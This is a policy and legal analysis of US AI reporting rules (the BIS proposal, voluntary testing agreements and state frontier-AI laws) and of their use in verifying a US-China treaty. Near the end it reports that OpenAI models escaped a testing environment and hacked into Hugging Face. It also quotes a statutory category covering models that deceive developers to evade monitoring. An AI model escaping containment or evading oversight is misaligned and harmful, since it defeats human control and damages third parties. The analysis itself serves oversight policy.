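The gap in the first row is surprising, since Biden's order had expressly required companies to report the location of each cluster. The proposed rule required BIS to ask questions about training, model weights, red-team tests, and other information about safety or national security, but not specifically about clusters. BIS could still have asked about them, because the list of topics was not exhaustive, but MIRI wanted a separate topic covering the location, capabilities, usage and security of each cluster.

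MIRI suggested asking owners what share of their computing power went to training, to running finished models and to work unrelated to AI. Answering would be harder for a cloud company than for a developer with its own data center, because the cloud company would have to find out what its customers were doing. BIS's proposed rule would have required a cloud company to declare a new cluster, but not to report each large run that a customer conducted on it.

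BIS wrote in its introduction to the rule that the government needed the results of any tests on the four subjects named in Biden's order, such as biological weapons, but the binding text left these subjects out and referred only to "relevant AI red-team testing". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, asked BIS to put them back in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024). METR also pointed out an awkward phrase about measures to "improve performance" on these tests. If a test measures whether a model can help make a biological weapon, improving its performance means making it more dangerous.

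The rule would have required companies to report test results but not to carry out tests. A developer that had never tested whether its model could help with weapons could have complied by saying so. If a treaty set limits based on what a model can do, the parties would need to require testing, and probably agree on a method, before the reports could show whether a country was staying within those limits.

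The rule would have covered incidents least well. BIS could have asked about a break-in under its final topic, national security risks, but the company might not have received the question until months after the break-in. That would be too late for the incident channel between the United States and China.

### Whether anyone could check the answers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have depended mainly on what companies told it. In its ordinary surveys, a company official certifies that the answers are complete and correct to the best of the company's knowledge, and BIS could have required the same here. BIS could also have used its existing power to inspect, but the new section set out no inspection program and did not require companies to keep logs of their training runs. A false answer would have carried legal risk only if BIS had some reason to doubt it.

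*Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024) proposed that BIS create a registry of large groups of advanced chips. Chaudhry wrote the comment for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. Chip-makers would report big sales, data centers would report the chips they held, and developers would name the hardware they had used for each declared run. If a chip-maker had sold 100,000 chips to a company that declared no cluster, BIS would have reason to investigate that company. Later, features built into the chips could provide a second check by confirming their approximate location and detecting unauthorized use.

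This is the most useful proposal in the comments for treaty verification, because it would expose many omissions without relying on the company under suspicion. It would work less well for chips sold before the registry began, and a chip-maker's records show who bought the hardware but not how the buyer used it. Chaudhry also asked for the raw data from red-team tests, including unusual results that companies might leave out of an average, and for anonymous profiles of the testers, so BIS could judge their expertise and conflicts of interest.

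Palisade Research proposed that BIS gather evidence from employees. They would have a way to tell BIS that their company's report was misleading, preferably with protection against retaliation, and each quarter BIS would interview staff it had chosen from different teams. An engineer is more likely than a chip-maker to know that the company has described a training run as something else, so this proposal would catch different kinds of false report from one that relies on chip-makers.

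### Objections to the thresholds, the workload and the storage of data

The Center for Data Innovation, part of a technology policy think tank, argued in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) that BIS should base its thresholds on performance instead of computing power, because a model trained with less computing power could be more dangerous than one trained with more. MIRI agreed that computing power was an imperfect measure, noting that the amount needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, two years after a training run of 10^26 operations, a developer could match its performance with 1.25 × 10^25, an eighth as many.

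MIRI nevertheless thought computing power was the best measure available, and the six-month look-ahead is a strong reason to keep it. A company can estimate how many operations a planned run will use, but nobody can measure the performance of a model that does not exist yet. With a performance threshold alone, BIS would usually have heard about a model only after its training. If models come to need less computing power, the better response is to revise the threshold, which BIS expected to do anyway. MIRI thought the threshold might have to come down, whereas BIS seems to have had raising it in mind, since it said that its updates might limit the number of additional companies covered.

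The Center for Data Innovation also worried that open-source models may have many contributors and no clear owner. This is a fair objection to BIS's questions about the "ownership and possession" of weights, but it is less convincing against the duty to notify, since someone has to control the large cluster used for a run above 10^26 operations.

Industry groups mostly objected to the workload. The Software & Information Industry Association thought BIS's estimate of 333 hours per company was too low. SIIA (2024) and CCIA both asked for reports once or twice a year, and CCIA also wanted 60 days to answer BIS's questions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) favored annual reports because each one would need contributions from the teams that ran the hardware, built and tested the models,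 forecast customers' demand and gave legal advice. None of the three groups offered its own estimate of the hours. Even if BIS's estimate had been too low by a factor of ten, the work would have occupied fewer than two full-time employees at each company, a small expense for the owner of a cluster of 100,000 advanced chips.

How often companies report matters more than the groups' comments suggest. With reports every six months, the look-ahead would just cover the time between reports, so companies would still declare every planned run before it began. With annual reports, a company could lawfully omit a run scheduled for the eighth month from its notice. Under the longer deadline that CCIA wanted, BIS would receive detailed answers about the declared run in the example above three weeks after the run ended instead of nine days before.

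All three groups asked whether a company would have to keep reporting a cluster it had already declared. BIS had partly answered this in the rule's introduction, where it said a company with no changes could file a simple notice to that effect, but it had not stated this clearly in the binding text. SIIA and CCIA also wanted a common method for counting operations, which a treaty would need too, and recommended the principles drawn up by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

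The companies' remaining worry was that BIS would become an attractive target for spies. Its files would describe how each leading developer protected its model weights, and under the rule, companies would send their notices to an ordinary government email address. SIIA warned that sending an encrypted attachment in one email and its password in another would help little if an intruder got into the inbox. It preferred a secure portal like the one the government's cybersecurity agency uses for software suppliers. METR thought email could work if BIS published a key for end-to-end encryption. BIS had acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive", promised to treat it as confidential and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. It could easily have adopted either suggestion.

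SIIA also urged BIS to collect less by asking only about matters closely tied to national defense. MIRI wanted BIS to collect more and sort it by sensitivity. BIS would give the strictest protection to algorithmic secrets, the location of weights and cybersecurity details, but could share the results of dangerous-capability tests with selected agencies. Sorting would be the more useful approach for a treaty, because a thief would learn far less from the total number of operations in a training run than from the method used to train the model.

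## The case against compulsion under the Defense Production Act

Most critics of Biden's reporting duty objected more to the President's use of a 1950 law about defense supplies than to the government knowing about large training runs. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025), a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, makes the fullest legal case and concludes that the order went beyond what the Act allows. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains more broadly that administrations of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy. Republicans called the reports "overreach" (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). The Software & Information Industry Association had asked BIS to confine its questions to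 matters closely tied to national defense.

### Whether the Act reaches beyond production

Mehra starts from the Act's declaration of policy, under which federal agencies should "ensure the adequacy of productive capacity and supply". Title I of the Act lets the President put defense orders ahead of other customers' orders, and Title III lets him pay companies to expand production. Section 705 belongs to Title VII, which collects miscellaneous powers. Mehra concedes that its wording on reports is broad but points out that the information must serve the "enforcement or administration" of the Act. She takes that to mean ensuring that the country has the goods and services it needs for defense. AI was not in short supply, since the industry earned more than $214 billion in the year after Biden's order. She suspects that the administration really wanted the reports to help it write future regulations.

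Mehra's argument has a gap because it addresses only "administration", even though she quotes the sentence Congress added in 2003 to cover studies of the industrial base. Officials can study whether an industry is able to support national defense even when nothing is in short supply. She also criticizes the order for pursuing vague social aims such as preventing fraud and labeling AI-generated content. Those phrases come from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle, which apply to the whole order. The reporting section aimed more narrowly to ensure that reliable AI was available, including for defense.

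Mehra's own list of lawful uses weakens her case further. She thinks the President could use the Act to make developers evaluate and train their models to counter cyberattacks on defense networks. If he can order the evaluation, he can probably also ask for the result.

Grabow's reading is also stricter than past practice. She thinks Trump exceeded the Act by using it to keep meat-processing plants open during the pandemic, and Biden by using it to speed up baby formula production. She may be right, since repeated use does not make a practice lawful. But Congress itself enacted much of the expansion she dislikes, and judges must apply the definition it wrote even if they think it unwise. According to Mehra, the 1950 definition of national defense covered military and atomic energy operations. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure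 after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Mehra is more persuasive when she asks for a clear connection, or "nexus", between what the President demands and the purpose of the Act. She takes the test from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), in which a federal appeals court struck down President Clinton's order against government contractors that permanently replaced striking workers. The court ruled that the order conflicted with federal labor law, so its remarks about nexus do not bind later judges. Even so, a judge reviewing an AI survey would probably ask how each item relates to the Act's purpose. BIS could easily explain why defense planners need to know how a developer protects its model weights, but it would struggle to justify a question about bias in hiring software.

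### Whether a standing duty is a study

An industry study normally answers a set question and then ends. BIS's 3D-printing survey, for example, is meant to identify barriers of qualification, cost and time, according to Newsroom America, and officials can stop collecting answers once they have identified them. The 2024 proposed rule had no such end point and would also have collected information about companies' plans, which critics can fairly describe as supervision.

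Defenders can argue from the text of section 705. It lets the President require companies to keep records, which implies that he may want to see them over time. It also lets him collect information "by regulation", which is a natural way to set up a repeated duty. Defenders can also point out that a single survey of the AI industry goes out of date quickly. Federal statistical agencies have repeated some surveys every month for decades, and these are still considered surveys, although those agencies have their own statutes.

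A court should probably care more about how officials use the reports than about how often they request them. If BIS wrote an assessment each year of what American AI companies could supply to the armed forces, and changed its questions as it learned, the quarterly reports would be data for a continuing study. If officials consulted the reports only to see whether a company had passed a limit, the critics would have the better argument. A treaty would push BIS toward the second use, because a verifier wants the same figures in the same form every time.

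### What courts now require of old statutes

For forty years, BIS could have relied on *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still give weight to a view that an agency has held consistently for a long time. BIS has long conducted surveys, but it has no comparable history of treating a permanent quarterly duty as a study.

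*Loper Bright* weakens the government's position less than critics sometimes suggest. The Court recognized that Congress can use words such as "appropriate" to leave a choice to an agency, and that a judge should then only check that the agency stays within the limits of the grant. Section 705 uses the word "appropriate" and refers to the President's discretion. A judge would therefore decide independently what "administration" and "industry studies" mean, but would leave the President considerable freedom over which questions to ask within those limits.

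Critics also rely on the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress before it takes action of extraordinary economic or political significance. Courts are especially suspicious when an agency finds a large new power in an old statute. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), for example, the Supreme Court refused to read permission to "waive or modify" student-aid rules as permission to cancel $430 billion of debt. Mehra thought a court might apply the doctrine to Biden's AI order, citing the cost of preparing the reports, possible delays to new products and the political attention AI was receiving. In 2024, legislators in 45 states introduced 694 bills related to AI, and 80 became law.

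The reporting duty looks small compared with the cases where the Court has used the major questions doctrine. BIS estimated that its 2024 proposed rule would take 5,000 hours a year, which at $500 an hour would cost $2.5 million a year, divided among some of the richest companies in the world. The state bills are weak evidence that a reporting form is a major question because they covered AI of every kind, though they do show that AI matters politically. A court would have more reason to apply the doctrine to a cap on training runs, for which the President would need separate authority anyway.

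The most relevant recent decision is the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a President "regulate" imports during an emergency but never mentions tariffs. Six justices held that the power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that only their reasoning about the statute's text and context is binding. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine, while Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary interpretation was enough.

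The binding part of the opinion helps defenders of the reporting power. The majority reasoned that Congress would have named tariffs if it had meant to authorize them, and in section 705 Congress did name reports, records and inspections. The majority also distinguished a 1976 case in which the Court had let a President charge fees on oil imports. It relied partly on the statute in that case, which let him take such action "as he deems necessary". Section 705 has similar wording. But these points concern the kind of demand the President may make and do not settle whether he may make it for the sake of a treaty.

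On that question, Roberts's opinion for three justices partly supports each side. He found it telling that no President had used the emergency statute for tariffs in half a century. Ordinary BIS surveys have decades of practice behind them, but using section 705 to verify a treaty would have no obvious precedent. Roberts also refused to exempt emergency statutes from the doctrine, so calling AI an emergency would not avoid it. He rejected a foreign-affairs exception for tariffs because the Constitution gives the tariff power to Congress alone, but he left open whether an exception might apply to "other powers that implicate foreign affairs".

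Three dissenters, Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito, favored a foreign affairs exception to the major questions doctrine. All three had joined Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett in the student-debt case, so the doctrine has six supporters in domestic disputes. If the government persuaded the dissenters that treaty reporting was a matter of foreign affairs, critics might lose their votes. The government would therefore have a reason to emphasize the treaty in answering a major questions challenge, but doing so would make it easier for critics to argue that the reports have little to do with the Defense Production Act.

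### Whether verifying a treaty serves the Act's purposes

If BIS collected chip counts to show China that the United States was keeping a promise, the government would need to argue that it was either administering the Act or studying the industrial base.

The claim about administration is weak. In June 2026 Trump invoked the Act to let defense companies negotiate voluntary agreements on bottlenecks in munitions production, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. A survey of missile suppliers would help officials administer those agreements. But a limit on training runs would come from the treaty, so officials who checked whether companies complied would be administering the treaty rather than the Act.

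The government has a stronger argument that the survey is a study of facts defense planners needed anyway, and that the treaty is a second use for them. It could also argue that arms control is part of national defense. American declarations would require some paperwork, but if they persuade China to make its own, the United States would learn about a rival's AI programs.

Mehra argues in her brief that courts defer more readily when Congress gives the President power in a field where he already has some of his own, such as foreign affairs. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), for instance, the Supreme Court upheld restrictions on entry to the United States that the President had justified on security grounds. Mehra thinks courts would probably also defer to an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities, if its purpose was to guard against foreign adversaries.

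Opponents could use that example against compulsion, because Mehra had in mind a government that collects information to protect itself from an adversary, whereas under a treaty with China it would collect information partly to reassure one. The argument from exchange also lacks an obvious limit. If China asked for figures on American soybean harvests in return for data about its AI companies, the government could use the same reasoning to call soybean reports a study of the defense industry. A judge would want a way to rule that out, and the best one is to require that the information be useful to American defense planners even if the other country never sees it.

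Opponents could also argue that the government's stated purpose is a pretext. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Commerce Department said it wanted to add a citizenship question to the census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Supreme Court found that this reason seemed contrived and sent the decision back. Section 705 requires officials to define the purpose of an inquiry before they begin, and a company could challenge that purpose on the same grounds. Its argument would be stronger if internal emails showed that treaty negotiators had written the questions and that no defense planner had asked for the answers. BIS would be safer if it openly stated both the treaty verification and defense purposes and produced a real study.

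A President who turned to section 705 because Congress had refused to pass an implementing statute would be in an even weaker position. Under *Medellín*, he cannot turn a non-self-executing treaty into domestic law on his own, and a challenger would say he was using a survey to do that. He could cite *Dames & Moore*, the 1981 case about claims against Iran, to argue that Congress had tolerated similar action, but the Court called that decision "exceedingly narrow" in the tariff case.

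Section 705 would most likely support treaty verification only as a by-product of a study that the government has its own reasons to conduct. Such a study could still cover a good deal, including the number of chips, large training runs, dangerous-capability tests and the security of weights. It would be a poor basis for a channel for reporting incidents, which requires information much faster than an industry study does.

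### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in February 2026 gave critics an example of how far officials might take the Act. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. On 24 February, Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until that Friday to back down, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). He said the Pentagon would otherwise either call the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Act to force it to adapt its model. DW also reported both threats. Hegseth later applied the label, which led to several lawsuits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. He does not appear to have issued an order under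 the Act.

Hegseth's threat did not involve section 705. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, concluded from the reporting that Hegseth was probably relying on Title I, which lets the President make companies accept contracts and lets him allocate their goods and services. Rozenshtein called this an enormous escalation from Biden's use of Title VII to ask for information.

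Rozenshtein thought the legal answer depended on what the Pentagon demanded. If it wanted the existing Claude model without the restrictions in Anthropic's contract, the government could have argued that it was buying the same product on different terms, and the Act's broad language on allocation would have helped. Demanding that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safeguards looks much more like ordering a new product. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the federal appeals court for the armed forces, who has written that if Congress wants the Act to make companies supply things they do not ordinarily sell, it should say so clearly.

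None of this makes a survey unlawful, and a court could reject everything Hegseth threatened and still uphold every BIS questionnaire. But his threats give companies a practical reason to be wary of surveys, because a developer that reports how well its model finds flaws in computer networks also tells the government what it might want to requisition. Companies might answer more fully if the law barred officials from using treaty reports to choose targets for Title I orders.

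Supporters of the Act also criticized the threat. Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress had not passed the Act "to give Donald Trump and Pete Hegseth tools to extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). She and Senator Andy Kim, both Democrats, warned that using the Act this way would destroy its bipartisan support. Any reporting duty based on the Act would depend on that support whenever the Act needed renewal by Congress.

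### What companies disclose voluntarily

Opponents of compulsion can point to a growing set of arrangements that companies have accepted voluntarily. A company that agrees to disclose something has little reason to sue over it, and it may offer help that officials would find hard to demand, such as engineers who explain how an unreleased model works. A company may decline a voluntary request, but it cannot legally lie in response, because knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime even when no law required the statement.

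The most useful of these arrangements are the testing agreements with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in 2024, when the center was called the AI Safety Institute. Wccftech's *Sovereign AI plays officially arrive* describes them as agreements to collaborate on safety research, testing and evaluation, with government access to major models before release. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that those three companies also agreed in May 2026 to share early versions of their models.

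These agreements can give the government better evidence from tests than the 2024 proposed rule would have, because CAISI leads the evaluations itself and the rule did not require anyone to run tests. However, officials can learn little from testing a finished model about how many chips the company owns or what else it has trained. An agreement to test models before release also might not cover a powerful model that a company develops for its own use and never releases.

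A treaty partner might accept CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers if the treaty dealt only with how to test models, as in the exchange of best practices that Bessent expects. The agreements would be much less useful for verifying a limit on training compute, because China would want to know about every large training run and CAISI can test only the models that companies bring to it.

In the summer of 2026, the White House added a broader review process to support an executive order of 2 June. Companies can choose to let the government vet their most advanced models before release, but the White House does not plan to publish the terms, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Only a select group of companies knows the details. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI labs were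 unhappy with this. In a coalition letter of 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) urged Trump to release the framework.

Secrecy makes the framework hard to use in a treaty. Another government cannot judge whether companies are following terms it has never seen, or notice when the White House changes them. American officials could show the terms to Chinese officials in confidence, but they would then be sharing a document they had withheld from American companies and the public.

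On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump now wants officials to use for AI. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* lists four commitments. Each company will monitor what its models can do and prevent them from hacking into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and then an outside auditor or evaluator will do the same. An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

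The accord gives the government almost no treaty data, because the auditors report to the company's own board. It does not commit a company to tell officials about its chips, its training runs or a break-in by one of its agents. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as telling companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* noted that it is not legally enforceable. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Their absence from the accord would matter to a verifier, because their companies rent out some of the largest computing clusters in the country.

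A treaty partner might still see some value in the accord. If companies let their outside auditors confirm a few figures to the government, such as the number of chips in each data center, China would have evidence from someone other than the company or American officials. The companies could agree on a common way to count those figures at their promised regular meetings. The Defense Production Act could help, since Title VII also lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defense that might otherwise break antitrust law. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

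Under all these arrangements, a company can refuse to join, or can join and then leave when the information becomes embarrassing or commercially valuable. Better auditing would not fix this. China would have most reason to worry about a company that had stopped reporting, and the United States would have no legal means of making it resume. Companies may also be cooperating now partly because of the powers that critics want to limit. Baker observed that officials can sometimes get what they want through consultation simply because they might have the authority to compel it. If a court adopted Mehra's reading of section 705, developers would have one less reason to volunteer.

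## The case for using state transparency laws

No federal rule has required AI developers to report their training runs or test results since Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which requires some safety disclosures, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws that start to apply in 2027. A summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes all three laws as following the same template.

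A treaty that drew on these laws would start from legal duties companies already have, without stretching a 1950 statute about defense supplies. The laws also have broader political support than Biden's order had. The Illinois bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has said it supports SB 53 and hinted that state laws could become the blueprint for a "national standard".

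### What California requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes fine-tuning and other later training, so a developer could not stay below the threshold by counting each stage as a separate run, which BIS's 2024 proposal might have allowed.

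Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A well-funded start-up could train a very large model and still fall below that threshold. At the working speed assumed earlier for Nvidia's H100, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour. Investors could supply that much before the company had sold anything. The start-up would still have to publish basic facts about its models and report serious incidents, but SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

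SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects unreleased model weights and uses outside evaluators. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm from a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control. The company chooses its own tests and decides which results would require action, but it must then follow its framework.

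When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security if it describes what it removed and keeps the full version for five years. For models it uses internally, it must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

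All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury
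- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior

The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a serious danger or a breach of the law. This protection partly achieves what Palisade Research wanted from BIS, but it relies on employees to come forward and does not provide for interviews.

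### What New York and Illinois add

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final, amended version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, bringing it closer to California's SB 53, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act. Illinois's law, SB 315, followed in July.

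| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
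| What officials may pass on | Incident and employee reports, to the federal government | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments, to "other governmental entities" | Incident reports, to the federal government |

Of these additions, the Illinois audit would be the most useful to a verifier, because someone outside the company would examine the evidence. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor with technical expertise and no financial interest in the company, and to give the auditor unredacted documents. But the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act's sections on frameworks and transparency, which do not require it to count its chips. State officials receive a redacted copy of the audit report.

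Two California bills from 2025 addressed who should audit AI systems. SB 813 proposed that state-approved private bodies certify the systems, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. A treaty that relied on private auditors would need a similar way to decide which ones to trust.

New York's law gives officials more room to ask for new information. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the new office consider further reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement containing "all the information required by the office". The listed items mostly concern the company's identity, owners and contacts, but the office could try to add the size and location of computing clusters. A court might doubt that a form for identifying companies can be used to demand such details,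 so the rulemaking power over reporting requirements looks like the safer basis.

### What companies have published and filed

The public can read the frameworks and the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The framework described how the company assesses the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by its own models and loss of control.

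SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal assessments from California's public records law, and the first anonymized annual report on incidents is not due until 1 January 2027, so outsiders cannot tell how many incidents companies reported in the law's first year or whether every large developer sent its summaries on time. Another government would have the same difficulty if the US government cited SB 53 as evidence that American companies were disclosing what they should.

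California does not appear to have collected a penalty under the law. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied that it had broken the law. The dispute was partly about what the framework meant, and similar disputes are likely when companies write the rules they must follow.

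SB 53 faced a more serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from an offline testing environment, connected to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The law did not cover the attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced the law, called the gap a mistake.

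SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain the gap. The attack caused no known death or injury, and the law treats purely financial damage as catastrophic only above $1 billion. The clause on deceptive models may be a closer fit, but prosecutors would have to show a material increase in catastrophic risk and address the exception for tests designed to elicit deception. OpenAI later asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for attempts to bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. Monitoring would help a company notice a break-in, but California would also need to change the definition of an incident to make the company report it.

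On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Eight other states' attorneys general had filed separate suits in October under their own laws on unfair and deceptive practices (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). These suits could produce much more detailed evidence than SB 53, because a plaintiff can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. But a lawsuit can take years and covers only the conduct in dispute, so it cannot replace regular reports from the whole industry.

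### How much treaty data the laws collect

None of the three statutes requires a company to report how many AI chips it has or where its clusters are. They regulate developers, so a cloud company that owns a very large cluster but trains no frontier model has no duties under them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the laws' requirements under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Legislators wanted to know how companies manage dangerous models, which requires less information about hardware than checking whether they comply with a limit on training.

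The laws use training compute to decide who must comply, but do not require developers to disclose it. If a company publishes a report because its model is a frontier model, readers can infer that training took more than 10^26 operations, but not whether it took twice or fifty times that many. They can make this inference only when the company releases the model.

The company in the earlier example starts a 29-day run on 25 April and finishes around 24 May. SB 53 does not require it to announce the run. If it uses the model internally from June and assesses the catastrophic risks, California might receive a summary of the assessment by September, but the summary need not include the training dates or the computing power used. If the company releases the model the following January, the public report would appear more than seven months after training ended.

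Registration in New York and Illinois can provide earlier evidence of a large training run. A company can become a frontier developer as soon as it starts a large enough run. If it also has enough revenue and develops the model in either state, it must have a current disclosure statement, and the state will publish its name. A new name on the list could therefore reveal a company's first large run, but not later ones.

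The laws provide more information about dangerous-capability tests, because large developers must summarize the results. As with the BIS proposal, each developer largely decides what to test. The laws also require developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, although the public version may omit the details a verifier would most want to check.

Of the provisions in state law, incident reporting comes closest to serving an existing diplomatic project, the warning channel between the United States and China. But often none of the three statutes would cover a break-in by an AI agent, the trigger Triolo thought likely, for the same reasons they did not cover the Hugging Face attack. Even when an incident qualifies, California's 15-day deadline is too slow for an urgent warning. The 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois would suit the channel better.

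### From state officials to Washington

State reports would help a treaty partner only if federal officials could obtain them. California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports to the federal government, but they must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The clause does not mention the quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments, which a separate provision restricts to people with a specific need to know. Illinois has similar rules. New York's office may send both incident reports and risk assessment summaries to other governmental entities, a term the act does not define. The term could literally include a foreign government, but the surrounding text is about coordination between agencies, so a court would probably not read it as permission to conduct diplomacy.

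In each state, officials may share the reports but do not have to. The federal government would have trouble requiring them to, because *Printz v. United States* (1997) bars Congress from ordering state officers to administer a federal program. The Supreme Court struck down a requirement that local police chiefs check handgun buyers' backgrounds, but it left open whether Congress may require states merely to provide information. BIS might try to demand the reports from states under section 705, which also covers state governments, but asking the companies directly would be simpler and legally safer.

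### Limits on states in foreign affairs

Article I of the Constitution bars states from making treaties and requires Congress's consent for any "agreement or compact" with a foreign power. Although many of the leading developers have their headquarters in California, the state could not sign its own verification treaty with China.

The rule on informal cooperation is less settled. In *Holmes v. Jennison* (1840), the governor of Vermont ordered the arrest of a man wanted for murder in Canada so that he could be handed over. Four justices thought even an informal understanding with Canada counted as an agreement, but the Court split evenly and set no precedent. Later practice has been more relaxed. California linked its market for carbon emission permits to Quebec's, and in 2020 a federal district judge rejected the Trump administration's argument that this violated the Constitution. A state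 would find it much harder to defend giving China confidential reports about American AI developers, because that would involve national security and an adversary.

Courts have also struck down state laws that intruded on foreign affairs even when those laws did not conflict with an international agreement. In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), the Supreme Court struck down, as applied, an Oregon law that let people in other countries inherit property only if their governments met certain conditions. The law had led state judges to criticize communist countries from the bench. The Court ruled against it although the federal government had said that it did not unduly interfere with foreign relations. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalized companies doing business with Burma because it undermined the discretion Congress had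 given the President over federal sanctions on that country.

*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is the closest case because it concerned a disclosure law. California required insurers to publish details of policies that they or their affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their families could make claims. President Clinton had made an agreement with Germany that favored settling claims through a voluntary international commission. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the President's policy preempted California's law, because the state was using "an iron fist where the President has consistently chosen kid gloves".

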